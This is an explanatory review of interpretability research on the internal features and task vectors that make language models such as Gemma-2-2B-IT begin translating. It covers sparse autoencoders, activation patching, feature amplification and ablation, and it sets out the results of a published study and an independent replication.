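# Features inside language models that start translation, and whether steering them works

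## Starting a task inside a language model, and the tools for observing it

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many of these models can translate, even though their makers did not build them as translation systems, but they do not always do so when asked. Given an English sentence and a request for Chinese, a model may reply to the sentence as if it were a chat message, write more on the same topic, or continue the English text from where it stopped. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show examples of each failure in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model with about two billion parameters (numerical weights set during training). They then got correct translations of the same inputs by changing the model's internal activity while it ran.

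A model may fail like this because it never learned the words or grammar it needs, because it can translate but doesn't detect that the prompt calls for a translation, or because it starts to translate but writes in the wrong language. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model between prompt and output, have looked for internal signals behind the last two causes. A task-initiation feature is an internal feature that they claim determines whether the model begins a given task, rather than how well it performs the task.

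### Where the ability comes from

Language models are usually thought to learn to translate from the many translations that were included in their training text unintentionally. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found that 1.4% of the training instances (documents, or pieces of documents) mixed English with another language, and that 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. These translations amounted to more than 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages. They also trained smaller models with and without the instances containing translations. Removing those instances cut a one-billion-parameter model's average score from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, when it translated into English from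 French, German, Spanish and Italian. With eight billion parameters, the losses were mostly 2 to 3 points. Removal weakened translation but did not eliminate it, and seemed to matter less in the larger model, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a cleaner version of the same experiment. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus German, Spanish or French. When they removed every document that contained two languages, about 2% of the text, the average BLEU score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with real translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the far more numerous documents that switch between languages without translating raised it to 12.4. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*,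 found that timing also matters. When they placed all the translated text at the start of training, the ability to translate disappeared completely after that text ran out.

A more recent result seems to point the other way. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, argue that a trained model translates mostly with machinery that it also uses within a single language: it reads the source sentence into a shared, language-independent representation and then writes the target sentence out of it. If so, how well a model translates from language S into language T should depend on how good it is at S and how good it is at T, with little left over for the particular pair. They fitted the sum

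BLEU(S, T) ≈ average + effect of S + effect of T

to the scores of two models, and it accounted for 93% of the variance in one and 88% in the other. Further training on text in one language alone also recovered a large part of the improvement that translated documents gave. The two findings are compatible, because Brinton and colleagues limit their claim to fully trained models and allow that translated text may still be necessary earlier on. It should also be said that their prompts contained two worked translations, so their scores describe translation after the prompt has already made the task plain.

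None of this explains what triggers translation on a given occasion. The training text is the same for every prompt that a finished model receives, and so are the weights, yet the outcome changes with small changes of wording. Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate out of English with a prompt that gave the language names in English ("French:"), and 69.1% of the outputs were in the right language. When they wrote each language's name in that language ("Français:"), the figure rose to 97.2%. With five worked examples in the prompt it reached 99.9%, and with bare language codes ("FR:") it fell to 18.8%. PaLM could write the languages all along. Something in its activity must have differed from one prompt to the next, and that is what the interpretability work tries to find. (The percentages count only the language of the output, so they do not separate a model that missed the task from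 one that took up the task and chose the wrong language.)

Training data also affects whether a model starts translating. Shao and colleagues checked 1,000 English-to-German outputs and found that the model trained on the full text wrote German 86.6% of the time, while the model trained without bilingual documents did so 43.6% of the time, even though the prompts included five examples. Most of the other outputs were in English. When the second model did write German, it also translated much worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU against 17.4.

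### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any signal a layer passes to later layers therefore has to appear in the residual stream, and altering the stream changes what those layers receive.

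Most of a layer's computation happens separately at each token position. The exceptions are the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later component responds to the combination by raising the probability of "Prize". Translation requires more of this copying, because heads have to bring information about the source sentence and the name of the target language from earlier positions to the position where the output begins.

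A prompt can state a task or show it through in-context examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", most models write "slow", although the prompt doesn't contain the word "opposite". Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, use prompts like this to study task vectors, which are taken from a model's activity on worked examples and make the model perform the same task without those examples. An instruction-free prompt gives the source text but no examples, and it names neither the task nor the target language. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, use one that consists of the letter Q, the source sentence and the letter A.

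The kind of model that receives the prompt also matters. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as Gemma-2-2B-IT (the "IT" stands for instruction-tuned), is a base model that developers have trained further on requests and suitable responses. Lasnier and colleagues work with base models, for which a lone sentence contains no request. When Gemma-2-2B-IT replies conversationally to a sentence it was told to translate, the prompt contains a request, but the model doesn't follow it. These are different failures, so a signal that fixes one won't necessarily fix the other.

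### Sparse autoencoders

The 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream are hard to read one by one, because a model seems to spread each concept over many numbers and to use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. It has an encoder and a decoder. Write h for the vector in the residual stream. The encoder computes

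a = JumpReLU(E·h + b)

and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of h:

ĥ = D·a + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant vectors, all of them learned. For the SAE that Wu and colleagues used, h has 2,304 entries and a has 16,384, about seven times as many. JumpReLU leaves an entry alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, that is, how strongly the feature is present at that token. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, meaning what the feature adds to the residual stream. Written out, the decoder's result is

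ĥ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₆₃₈₄w₁₆₃₈₄ + c

where almost all of the activations are zero. Training looks for matrices that keep two quantities small at once, the squared distance between h and ĥ and the number of active features. Lieberum and colleagues, who released more than 400 such SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, fix every decoder direction at length one, so that the activation alone gives the size of a feature's contribution.

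An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers infer what a feature means from the texts on which it is active and from what happens when they change it. The SAE's reconstruction is also incomplete. Of the kinds of text Lieberum and colleagues tested, their SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, which is a concern for research on translation. They suspect the cause is that the training text was mostly English. Another concern is that Wu and colleagues applied an SAE trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned one. However, Lieberum and colleagues found that on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, base-model SAEs disturbed the instruction-tuned model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs made for that model did, though they did not test translation separately.

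### Changing the activity and watching the output

A feature that is active whenever a model translates might still be a by-product of translation. To learn whether it has any influence, researchers intervene. In activation patching they replace one component's activity in one run with its activity from another run, and measure the effect on the output. Lasnier and colleagues, for instance, write a clean prompt with five sentences and their translations, followed by a new sentence. A corrupted prompt has the same source sentences, but with translations in a jumble of other languages. They record what an attention head puts out on clean prompts, run the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrite that one head's output with the recorded average, and compute

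Δ = log p(correct token, with the patch) − log p(correct token, without it)

If the patch raises the probability of the correct token from 2% to 20%, Δ is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and the head evidently carries some information about the target language. A head that makes no difference scores 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts in this example consist of sentences with correct translations, so a head that detects that the sentences are translations would behave the same on both, and patching would miss it. Finding that head requires corrupting the prompt in a different way.

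Steering means changing internal activity while the model runs, with its weights left as they are. The studies of translation use three operations for this and for the tests that go with it:

- adding a vector v to the residual stream, usually scaled by some factor α, so that h becomes h + αv;
- multiplying a feature's activation by a number greater than one, which is amplification;
- setting the activity of a feature or an attention head to zero, which is ablation.

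Multiplying an SAE feature's activation a by k changes only one term of the decoder's sum, so it shifts the residual stream by (k − 1)·a·w, where w is the feature's decoder direction. If the activation is 3, doubling it adds 3w and zeroing it subtracts 3w. If the activation is 0, multiplying it by any k adds nothing. Amplification can therefore strengthen a weak signal but cannot supply a missing one. Adding a vector, by contrast, shifts the residual stream by the same amount whether or not the model had begun to form the signal, even on inputs where the signal isn't needed.

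Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from these interventions. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when they remove or corrupt the component. It is sufficient if inserting its activity into a run that lacked the behaviour produces the behaviour. An effect is specific if the intervention changes only that behaviour, and the same intervention on randomly chosen components does not produce the effect. Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If either of two heads can produce a behaviour on its own, removing one changes little, so both look unnecessary. Restoring only one head does nothing when the behaviour needs both, so each looks insufficient.

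### Scoring the translations

The studies judge the outputs with automatic measures, most of which compare the output with a human translation (the reference).

| Measure | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap of words and short phrases with the reference, from 0 to 100 | Higher |
| COMET | Translation quality as estimated by a neural network whose scores agree well with human judgements | Higher |
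| MetricX | Amount of error as estimated by a neural network, from 0 to 25 | Lower |
| Target-language accuracy | Share of outputs that a language-identification program finds to be in the requested language | Higher |

Wu and colleagues also measure a hallucination rate, for which lower is better. They had another language model judge the outputs, and they count any output that is unfaithful to the source as a hallucination, including empty outputs, outputs in the wrong language and failures to translate. This is broader than the everyday sense, in which a model makes things up.

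An average quality score reflects both whether a model starts translating and how well it translates. An English sentence copied unchanged scores close to zero in BLEU against a German reference, however well the model could have translated it. If a model translates seven sentences out of ten and chats about the other three, an intervention that makes it translate those three will raise the average without improving the other seven translations. A gain in BLEU or COMET is therefore hard to interpret without target-language accuracy or a count of failed attempts. Target-language accuracy also misses some failures, because a fluent German reply to an English question counts as German even though it answers the question instead of translating it.

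## The case for a small set of translation-starting features

Wu and colleagues at Tianjin University and Alibaba published their study in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They claim that a small number of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B-IT control whether the model begins to translate, and that these features carry no knowledge of any particular language. On this view, when the model answers an English sentence with small talk instead of a Chinese translation, it has enough knowledge of Chinese, but the features that should start the translation are too weak. If that is right, strengthening the features should turn off-task replies into translations, and removing them should produce off-task replies to sentences the model would otherwise have translated.

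To test this, Wu and colleagues first looked for these features among the 425,984 in the SAEs for the model's 26 layers. They searched using 98 English sentences with Chinese translations from WMT24++, a collection of human translations for testing translation systems. They set aside about 900 other sentence pairs for the later experiments, so they did not test the features on the same sentences they had used to find them.

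### From 425,984 features to 45

In the first stage, Wu and colleagues looked for features that are often active when the model processes a translation prompt. They checked three tokens in each prompt: the last token of the source text, the token that names the target language, and the last token of the prompt. By the end of the source text, the model has processed everything it must translate, and at the end of the prompt it produces the first word of its reply. A feature counts as present in a prompt if its activation is above zero at any of these tokens, because the signal could appear in more than one place. It passes if it is present in at least 60% of the prompts, or 59 of the 98.

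In Gemma-2-2B-IT, 1,004 features passed, about one in 424. In the larger, 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT, 2,485 passed. The share of features that pass rises with depth along a similar curve in both models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models of different sizes represent abstract tasks in a similar way. But without an equivalent curve for prompts about other tasks, the rise could equally be a general property of later layers.

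Frequent activity is a weak filter. A feature that responds to the names of languages, or simply to the ends of sentences, would pass it too. The second stage therefore describes what each candidate does to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues run the residual-stream vector through the SAE, force the activation of one feature, number j, up to a fixed high value α, and leave every other activation alone. The *feature influence vector* is the difference that this makes to the decoder's result:

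v = ĥ (with aⱼ set to α) − ĥ

All the other terms in the decoder's sum cancel, which leaves

v = (α − aⱼ)·wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's decoder direction. If α were 50 and the feature's natural activation 10, v would be 40 times wⱼ. Wu and colleagues call this vector context-dependent. Its length does vary from sentence to sentence, but by this formula its direction stays the same as long as α is larger than the natural activation.

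The third stage compares directions. Wu and colleagues rescale each vector to length one, stack n of them as the rows of a matrix U, and compute

ρ = largest eigenvalue of (1/n)·UᵀU

They call ρ the PCA consistency score, after principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best sums up a set of vectors. The score is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along that direction. Identical vectors score 1, and n vectors at right angles to each other score 1/n. Two vectors at an angle θ score (1 + |cos θ|)/2, so a pair at 60 degrees scores 0.75. The threshold is 0.95. Two vectors pointing broadly the same way reach it only if they are within about 26 degrees of each other. They reason that features that do one job together should push the residual stream in the same direction.

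Wu and colleagues grouped the candidates by layer and gave each group a score. They also measured how closely each single feature lines up with the main direction of its group, and most of them did badly, with medians often below 0.4. A few scored above 0.95. Those few, 45 in all, are the final set of translation-initiation features for Gemma-2-2B-IT. (The rule for groups and the rule for single features fit together awkwardly, since a layer whose typical candidate scores below 0.4 cannot reach 0.95 as a group.)

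Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, give a clearer account of how the filter can work in practice. They built a replication on the code that Wu and colleagues released, and the procedure they describe differs from the published one in several ways:

- They check the token just before the source text, the last token of the target language's name, and the last token of the correct translation, which they append to the prompt.
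- They discard features with an average activation of 10 or less and keep the 50 strongest at each of these tokens, so at most 150 candidates go forward.
- They ablate each candidate on every sentence, under several wordings of the instruction, and record how the model's internal vector at the last token changes. A candidate survives if one direction accounts for at least 95% of the variation in those changes.

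The score in this version measures whether one feature has the same effect on different prompts, while the score in the published version measures whether different features in a layer have the same effect as each other. The totals for English to Chinese were still close, at 42 and 45 features.

### Removing and doubling the features

Wu and colleagues next tested whether the features that passed the filter affect translation. In each layer, they sorted the candidates into three bands by how closely they aligned with the group: low (below 0.5), medium (0.5 to 0.95) and high (above 0.95). They then had the model translate the held-out English sentences into Chinese while they multiplied the activations in one band by 0 or by 2 each time the model produced a token.

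Changing the high group altered the output dramatically, while changing the low group had a negligible effect. This comparison is the best part of the design because all three groups consist of features that are active on most translation prompts, and the researchers changed each group in the same way. If disturbing any commonly active features were enough to send the model off task, disturbing the low group should have done so too. The low group is also large, with more than half of the candidates in many layers. Wu and colleagues go further and call the effect directly proportional to the consistency score, but a comparison of three groups can't establish that.

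The largest reported effect comes from layer 25. Ablating its high-consistency features raised the hallucination rate by 47.99 percentage points, from 19.15% to about 67%, and lowered COMET by 8.49 points, from 73.62 to about 65. Layer 25 is the model's last layer (counting from zero), so a change there directly affects the choice of the next word.

These two figures are hard to reconcile if the model didn't attempt a translation in any of the new failures. Spread over the 48% of outputs that newly failed, a drop of 8.49 is only about 18 COMET points per output, which seems small for a translation that turns into an unrelated English reply. The way Wu and colleagues count hallucinations probably explains this. They ask the judging model separately whether the output is unrelated in meaning to the source, whether it leaves anything untranslated that should have been translated, whether it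 repeats words for no reason, and what language it is in. A decent Chinese translation can therefore count as a hallucination if it leaves one phrase in English or repeats one phrase. Many of the failures at layer 25 may have been of this milder kind, where the model began to translate but did it worse.

To study individual features more closely, Wu and colleagues separately doubled two of the strongest, feature 2291 in layer 12 and feature 3517 in layer 13.

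| Gemma-2-2B-IT, English to Chinese | COMET | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.62 | 19.15% |
| Feature 2291 of layer 12 doubled | 77.98 | 10.42% |
| Feature 3517 of layer 13 doubled | 77.83 | 10.22% |

On 900 sentences, this means that doubling feature 2291 cut the number of unfaithful outputs from about 172 to about 94, a large effect for changing one number out of the 16,384 in a layer. By the same arithmetic as before, if the whole gain in COMET came from the 8.73% of outputs that stopped being unfaithful, each of them improved by about 50 points, as one would expect when a chatty reply is replaced by a real translation. That improvement is so large that some outputs the judge had already accepted probably got better too.

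Doubling an inactive feature does nothing, so feature 2291 must have been active on the inputs where doubling it got the model to translate. The model already had the vocabulary and grammar to translate those inputs, but the feature's signal was too weak to take effect.

Wu and colleagues found both features using only English and Chinese, yet doubling the features' activations also lowered the hallucination rate for Japanese, Russian and Arabic. This is their main reason for thinking that the features encode the instruction to translate and nothing about a particular language. They then used the activation of such features to choose sentences for fine-tuning the two Gemma models and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B.

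### How a feature might start a translation

Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the first words of the model's replies. The unmodified model often puts a short label before its translations, so they listed these "translation-framing tokens" for each language. The Chinese list contains "zh:", "Translation:" and "Chinese (Simplified):", and the Russian one includes "Перевод:" ("translation"). With amplification, the model produced such labels more often in all four languages. For Arabic, the rate rose from 46.4% to 77.1%.

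The proposed mechanism depends on a language model's output becoming part of the text it is continuing. After the model has written "Translation:", the natural continuation is a translation, whereas after an opening comment on the subject of the sentence, it is more comment. A small push at the first word can therefore determine what the whole reply becomes. Wu and colleagues describe the feature as forcing the model to commit to the task at the start, which makes it less likely to drift off topic later.

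This would explain how one feature in the middle of the network can have such a large effect on the output. It also fits the idea of a task-initiation feature, because a label doesn't specify how to translate any particular word. However, the evidence is only that the labels and the better translations increase together. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the labels cause the improvement, for instance by writing "Translation:" at the start of the reply without changing the features. Labels also can't fully explain which translations succeed. With either feature doubled, at least 29% of the Arabic outputs were still unfaithful, and if the 77.1% comes from the same outputs, more than 6% of them had a label and were still unfaithful.

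In the English-to-Chinese example among their case studies, doubling feature 2291 replaces a conversational reply with the Chinese translation.

Nguyen and colleagues show two similar cases at greater length, using a different feature, number 5717 in layer 10. In one, the source is an informal English post by someone who has turned an air purifier up to maximum because of the smell of wood dust, and who feels that this is passive-aggressive towards a man who opposes masks. The unmodified model first wrote in English, as if it had written the post, that the topic was very sensitive and that it was looking for advice on how to handle the situation with him. It then wrote "Translation:" and gave the Chinese. When Nguyen and colleagues doubled the feature, the reply began with "Translation:", followed by the Chinese. When they set it to zero, the model wrote the English preamble again but still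 gave the Chinese afterwards.

The other source text is a news report about strikes in Germany. The unmodified model writes a sentence of English summary before its translation, and ablation leaves only an English summary. With amplification, the model starts directly in Chinese, although it leaves "tear gas" in English mid-sentence. This is consistent with a feature that affects whether the model starts translating and not its vocabulary, though two examples are weak evidence. Some of the COMET gains may come from removing extra text before the translation, since the unmodified model did translate in both examples, but only after writing something else, which amplification mostly removed.

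### What is publicly known about features 2291 and 3517

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists both features with short descriptions written by language models. None of these descriptions mentions translation. One description of feature 2291 is "technical or mathematical symbols and terms", and others refer to section headings and to LaTeX, a typesetting language used for scientific papers. The description of feature 3517 refers to results, methods and proofs in academic papers.

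These descriptions are guesses by a language model, and they concern the base model reading general text, where requests to translate are presumably rare. A feature could well have a different role in an instruction-tuned model that has just received a request. The features' high activation rates are harder to dismiss. According to Neuronpedia, feature 2291 is active on 60.2% of tokens in a large collection of general text, and feature 3517 on 63.8%. A feature that is active on most tokens of any text would pass the first stage of the search whether or not it was connected with translation, so the case for these two features has to rest on the interventions.

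Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that each feature's decoder direction most strongly promotes and suppresses when applied directly to the model's output. Neither "Translation:" nor any other framing label is among the ten most promoted tokens for either feature. If doubling the features produces more labels, it probably does so through later layers responding to the change in the residual stream. Features 2291 and 3517 also share six of their ten most promoted tokens and six of their ten most suppressed tokens. They may well be one signal that two separately trained SAEs each picked up, since whatever layer 12 leaves in the residual stream is still there when layer 13, the next layer, adds to it. That would explain why doubling either feature gives almost the same scores. If such duplication is common among the 45 features, they represent fewer than 45 distinct signals.

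### An independent replication

A September 2026 replication by Nguyen and colleagues supports the central idea more than the particular features. Of the 42 features they found for English to Chinese in Gemma-2-2B-IT, only feature 5717 of layer 10 behaves like a switch. They tested on 862 held-out sentences and intervened only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues had intervened at every step. Doubling feature 5717 raised the COMET score by 4.61 points from 63.33, and setting the feature to zero lowered the score by 5.85. None of the other 41 features raised the score by as much as 2 points when doubled.

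They also ran a more direct test of whether the feature starts the task. A language-identification program checked every output, and they counted an output as a non-translation if it was empty, if it was in the wrong language, or if the program could not identify the language with confidence. The unmodified model failed in this way on 35.6% of the sentences. Doubling feature 5717 brought that down to 21.9%, and ablating it pushed it up to 52.9%. Unlike a change in COMET, this is a direct count of failed attempts. (Their COMET baseline is ten points lower than the one Wu and colleagues report for the same model and language pair. Nguyen and colleagues cut off every reply at 128 tokens, which may account for part of the gap.)

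The same procedure found a counterpart in the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a later Google model. Doubling feature 2456 of layer 20 raised the English-to-Chinese COMET score by 1.40, and ablating it lowered the score by 3.29. Without amplification, Gemma 3 fails to translate 10.6% of the time, much less often than the earlier model, so amplification has less to correct.

Neither feature 2291 nor feature 3517 is among the 42. The extra requirement of an average activation above 10 may have excluded them. Nguyen and colleagues did not try doubling either feature, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted the gains that Wu and colleagues measured. But working independently from the same model, SAEs and published code, they found a different feature with an effect of about the same size, 4.61 COMET points against 4.36 for feature 2291. Results from two groups and two generations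 of Gemma now support the idea that one direction in the residual stream can start a translation. There is much less evidence that Gemma-2-2B-IT has several dozen such features, since nearly all the features that passed the consistency filter in the replication did little or nothing when doubled.

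## The case for a task vector built from the prompt

Wu and colleagues looked for features specific to translation. In an older account, translation is one task among many, and the model handles each task by compressing the task information in the prompt into a single vector, which it then uses to process the input. The same mechanism would build a vector for "translate into French", for "give the opposite" and for "name the capital city". A model that chats instead of translating would have built a weak vector, or one for some other task, and inserting the right vector should fix the problem.

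### The two original recipes

Two groups arrived at this idea independently in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with short lists of word pairs. Suppose the examples are "bonjour → hello, chien → dog" and the model has to translate "maison". If the model compresses the examples into a vector, it should be possible to take that vector from one run and use it in another. Their procedure has four steps:

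1. Write the examples followed by a dummy word and an arrow: "bonjour → hello, chien → dog, livre →".
2. Run the first L layers and record the residual stream at the last arrow. This is the task vector θ.
3. Start a new run on "maison →", with no examples.
4. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy word keeps information about "maison" out of θ. The short second prompt ensures that the later layers can't look back at the examples. With S for the examples and x for the new word, the claim is

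model(S, x) ≈ f(x; θ(S))

where f is the model running on x alone with θ inserted. Hendel and colleagues tried different values of L on separate data and found that an intermediate layer worked best in every model.

They tested 18 simple tasks on seven models. The vector preserved roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt, whereas a bare word with no vector gave an accuracy of only 10 to 20%. The results for translation varied more:

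| Model and direction | Bare word | Bare word with task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| LLaMA 13B, French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to French | 16% | 28% | 60% |
| Pythia 2.8B, French to English | 10% | 64% | 82% |

In all three Pythia models that Hendel and colleagues tested, the vector worked better for translating into English than out of it. The three LLaMA models show the opposite pattern on average. The Pythia result therefore doesn't support a general explanation that a vector for translating into English has less to specify because these models write English by default.

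In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave the model a prompt with examples of one task and inserted the vector of a different task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time, so the vector outweighed the examples. None of the three pairs of tasks they report involved translation.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads instead of taking the whole residual stream. They first recorded what each head h puts out at the last token of prompts with correct examples, and averaged it to get āₕ. Then they shuffled the examples ("bonjour → dog, chien → hello"), so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and patched in one head's average at a time:

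effect of h = p(correct token, with āₕ patched in) − p(correct token, without it)

They averaged this effect over many tasks, kept the heads with the largest values, and added up those heads' outputs for the task they wanted:

v = sum of āₕ over the selected heads

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the function vector is built from 10 of the 448 attention heads. These heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. So in this account, general-purpose heads carry a description of whatever task the prompt contains, and none are specific to translation. The heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, which here would be "hello" and "dog".

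To test the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On English-to-French translation, GPT-J reached 44.7%. These percentages cover only words the model already got right with ten examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out and are a fair test of whether it starts the task.

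The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day". With the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours". On a similar prompt about the word "link", it gave "lien" and wrote the rest of the sentence in French too. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the translation of single words. But in these tests they added the vector at every new token, which may partly explain why the model continued in French.

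### What the vector contains

The evidence that the vector acts as a name for the task is mixed. Hendel and colleagues applied the model's output step directly to θ to see which tokens it promotes. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 included "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. But most of the other 18 were unrelated to translation, as were all the tokens in the equivalent lists for GPT-J and Pythia 12B. The English-to-French function vector in GPT-J promotes what Todd and colleagues call nonsense tokens.

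"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" also tests whether the English-to-French vector works only by promoting certain tokens. A new vector built to promote the same top 100 tokens produced correct translations only 4.8% of the time. The effect of a function vector also falls off sharply when it is added in the late layers. If the vector simply raised the probability of French words, it should work there too, so it probably triggers further computation in the layers that follow.

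*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, and that once inserted it works like a single representative example. An English-to-French vector would then resemble an averaged pair of words more than the instruction "translate into French". If so, we shouldn't expect inserting a vector to do more than adding one good example to the prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of Gemma-2 2B, similarly describes the model as building a representation of each example using the others as context, then combining these representations.

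Function vectors can be composed to some extent, which would be useful if one wanted to assemble a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues computed

v(capital of the last item) = v(last item) + v(capital of the first item) − v(first item)

and applied it to lists of countries. The sum gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic failed for translation. When the task was to translate the last word in a list into French, ten examples gave 45%, a vector taken directly from such examples 16%, and the composed vector 6%.

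### Hiding the examples partway through the model

Hendel and colleagues only used tasks with one-token answers, but translating a sentence involves much more than translating a single word. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, tested whole sentences, mainly between English and French. Their prompts contained five translated sentences followed by a new one, with "Q:" before each source sentence and "A:" before each translation. These labels don't name a language, so the model has to infer the task from the examples and, in some versions of the prompt, from an instruction at the top.

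The experiment hides this context from a chosen layer and all later ones. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, and the score determines how much it copies from there. Sia and colleagues added minus infinity to the scores of all the context tokens, which made the attention to them zero. When this masking starts at layer 10, the later layers can use information that has already reached the new sentence but can't get any more from the examples. They then moved the starting point up one layer at a time and measured BLEU.

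When Sia and colleagues hid the context from an early layer onward, the models scored close to zero. As they moved the starting layer later, the score jumped over a few middle layers, then levelled off near the score with nothing hidden, which means the examples were no longer needed. They call the layer where the score levels off the task recognition point. It came at about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM (3 billion), and between layers 13 and 15 of 32 in two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning didn't noticeably change where the score levelled off, and in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, neither did the number of examples.

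The models reached this point earlier when translating into English. In a first version of the study, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) used the original LLaMA 7B and put it at about layer 14 for French to English and layer 18 for English to French. They also checked whether the later layers stop using the input entirely. Hiding the source sentence along with the examples lowered LLaMA's score much more, and the score never returned to normal, however late the hiding began. So by the middle of the network, the model no longer uses the examples but still uses the sentence it is translating.

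If the examples are useless after layer r, the model can skip all further computation on them. With n layers and k examples, the share of processing saved is roughly

(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

For Llama 3.1, with r = 14, n = 32 and k = 5, the formula gives a saving of 18/32 × 5/6, or about 47%. Sia and colleagues report it as 45% in one place and about 50% in another. This is an estimate rather than a measured gain in speed, and it assumes that the new sentence and its translation are together about as long as one example. Elsewhere they put the levelling-off for English to French at around layer 16, which would lower the saving to 42%.

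These results fit the task-vector account but don't prove it. They show that, by a certain layer, information about the task has moved from the examples to later tokens. It could be in one vector at the last token, as Hendel and colleagues propose, or spread over every token of the source sentence, since all of those tokens could attend to the examples in earlier layers.

A small training experiment supports the idea that task recognition happens in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 usually continues in the source language when it gets a sentence with no examples or instruction. Sia and colleagues trained a small correction to one layer at a time, with the rest of the model frozen. They used 800 sentence pairs, far too few to teach a model French. Training a single layer could be enough to make the model translate, and the best layers were just before the task recognition point. Training later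 layers helped much less. With only 400 pairs, no single layer was enough for English to French.

One of Sia and colleagues' findings seems to conflict with Todd and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible. Sia and colleagues trained switches that turn heads off and found that only about 10% of the heads in GPT-Neo and BLOOM were dispensable for translation. They conclude that no small group of specialised heads exists, but their method counts every head that contributes to the translation in any way. Ten heads could carry the description of the task while hundreds of others perform the translation.

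### Splitting a task vector into features

If a task vector starts a translation, an SAE should be able to show what the vector is made of, and perhaps connect it with the features that Wu and colleagues found. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this on Gemma 1 2B, an earlier Google model with 18 layers. They used 23 simple tasks, six of which involved translating single words between English and French, Spanish or Italian. For each task, they averaged the layer 12 residual stream at the arrows.

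Passing this average through an SAE gave poor results. More than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had noticeably less effect on the model than the original. This is partly because the SAE was trained on the residual stream at individual tokens, not on averages over many prompts. If one prompt in ten contains a word that activates some feature at strength 6, the average contains 0.6 of that feature's direction. Many such remnants add up to a vector that doesn't resemble the residual stream at any single token. A second method, which skips the encoder and searches directly for a few features that add up to the task vector, also failed.

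The solution they found, *task vector cleaning*, gives up on reproducing the vector and looks for features that reproduce its effect. It starts from the activations a that the SAE assigns to the task vector, decodes them into a vector, and adds this vector at the arrow in prompts without examples. It then adjusts a by gradient descent to reduce

loss(a) = −log p(correct answers, with the decoded vector added) + λ·(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

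The first term is small when the vector makes the model give the right answers. The second penalises every active feature, so a feature that doesn't help with the task shrinks to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features. The procedure stops when the number of active features hasn't changed for 50 steps, which takes about 40 seconds for Gemma 1.

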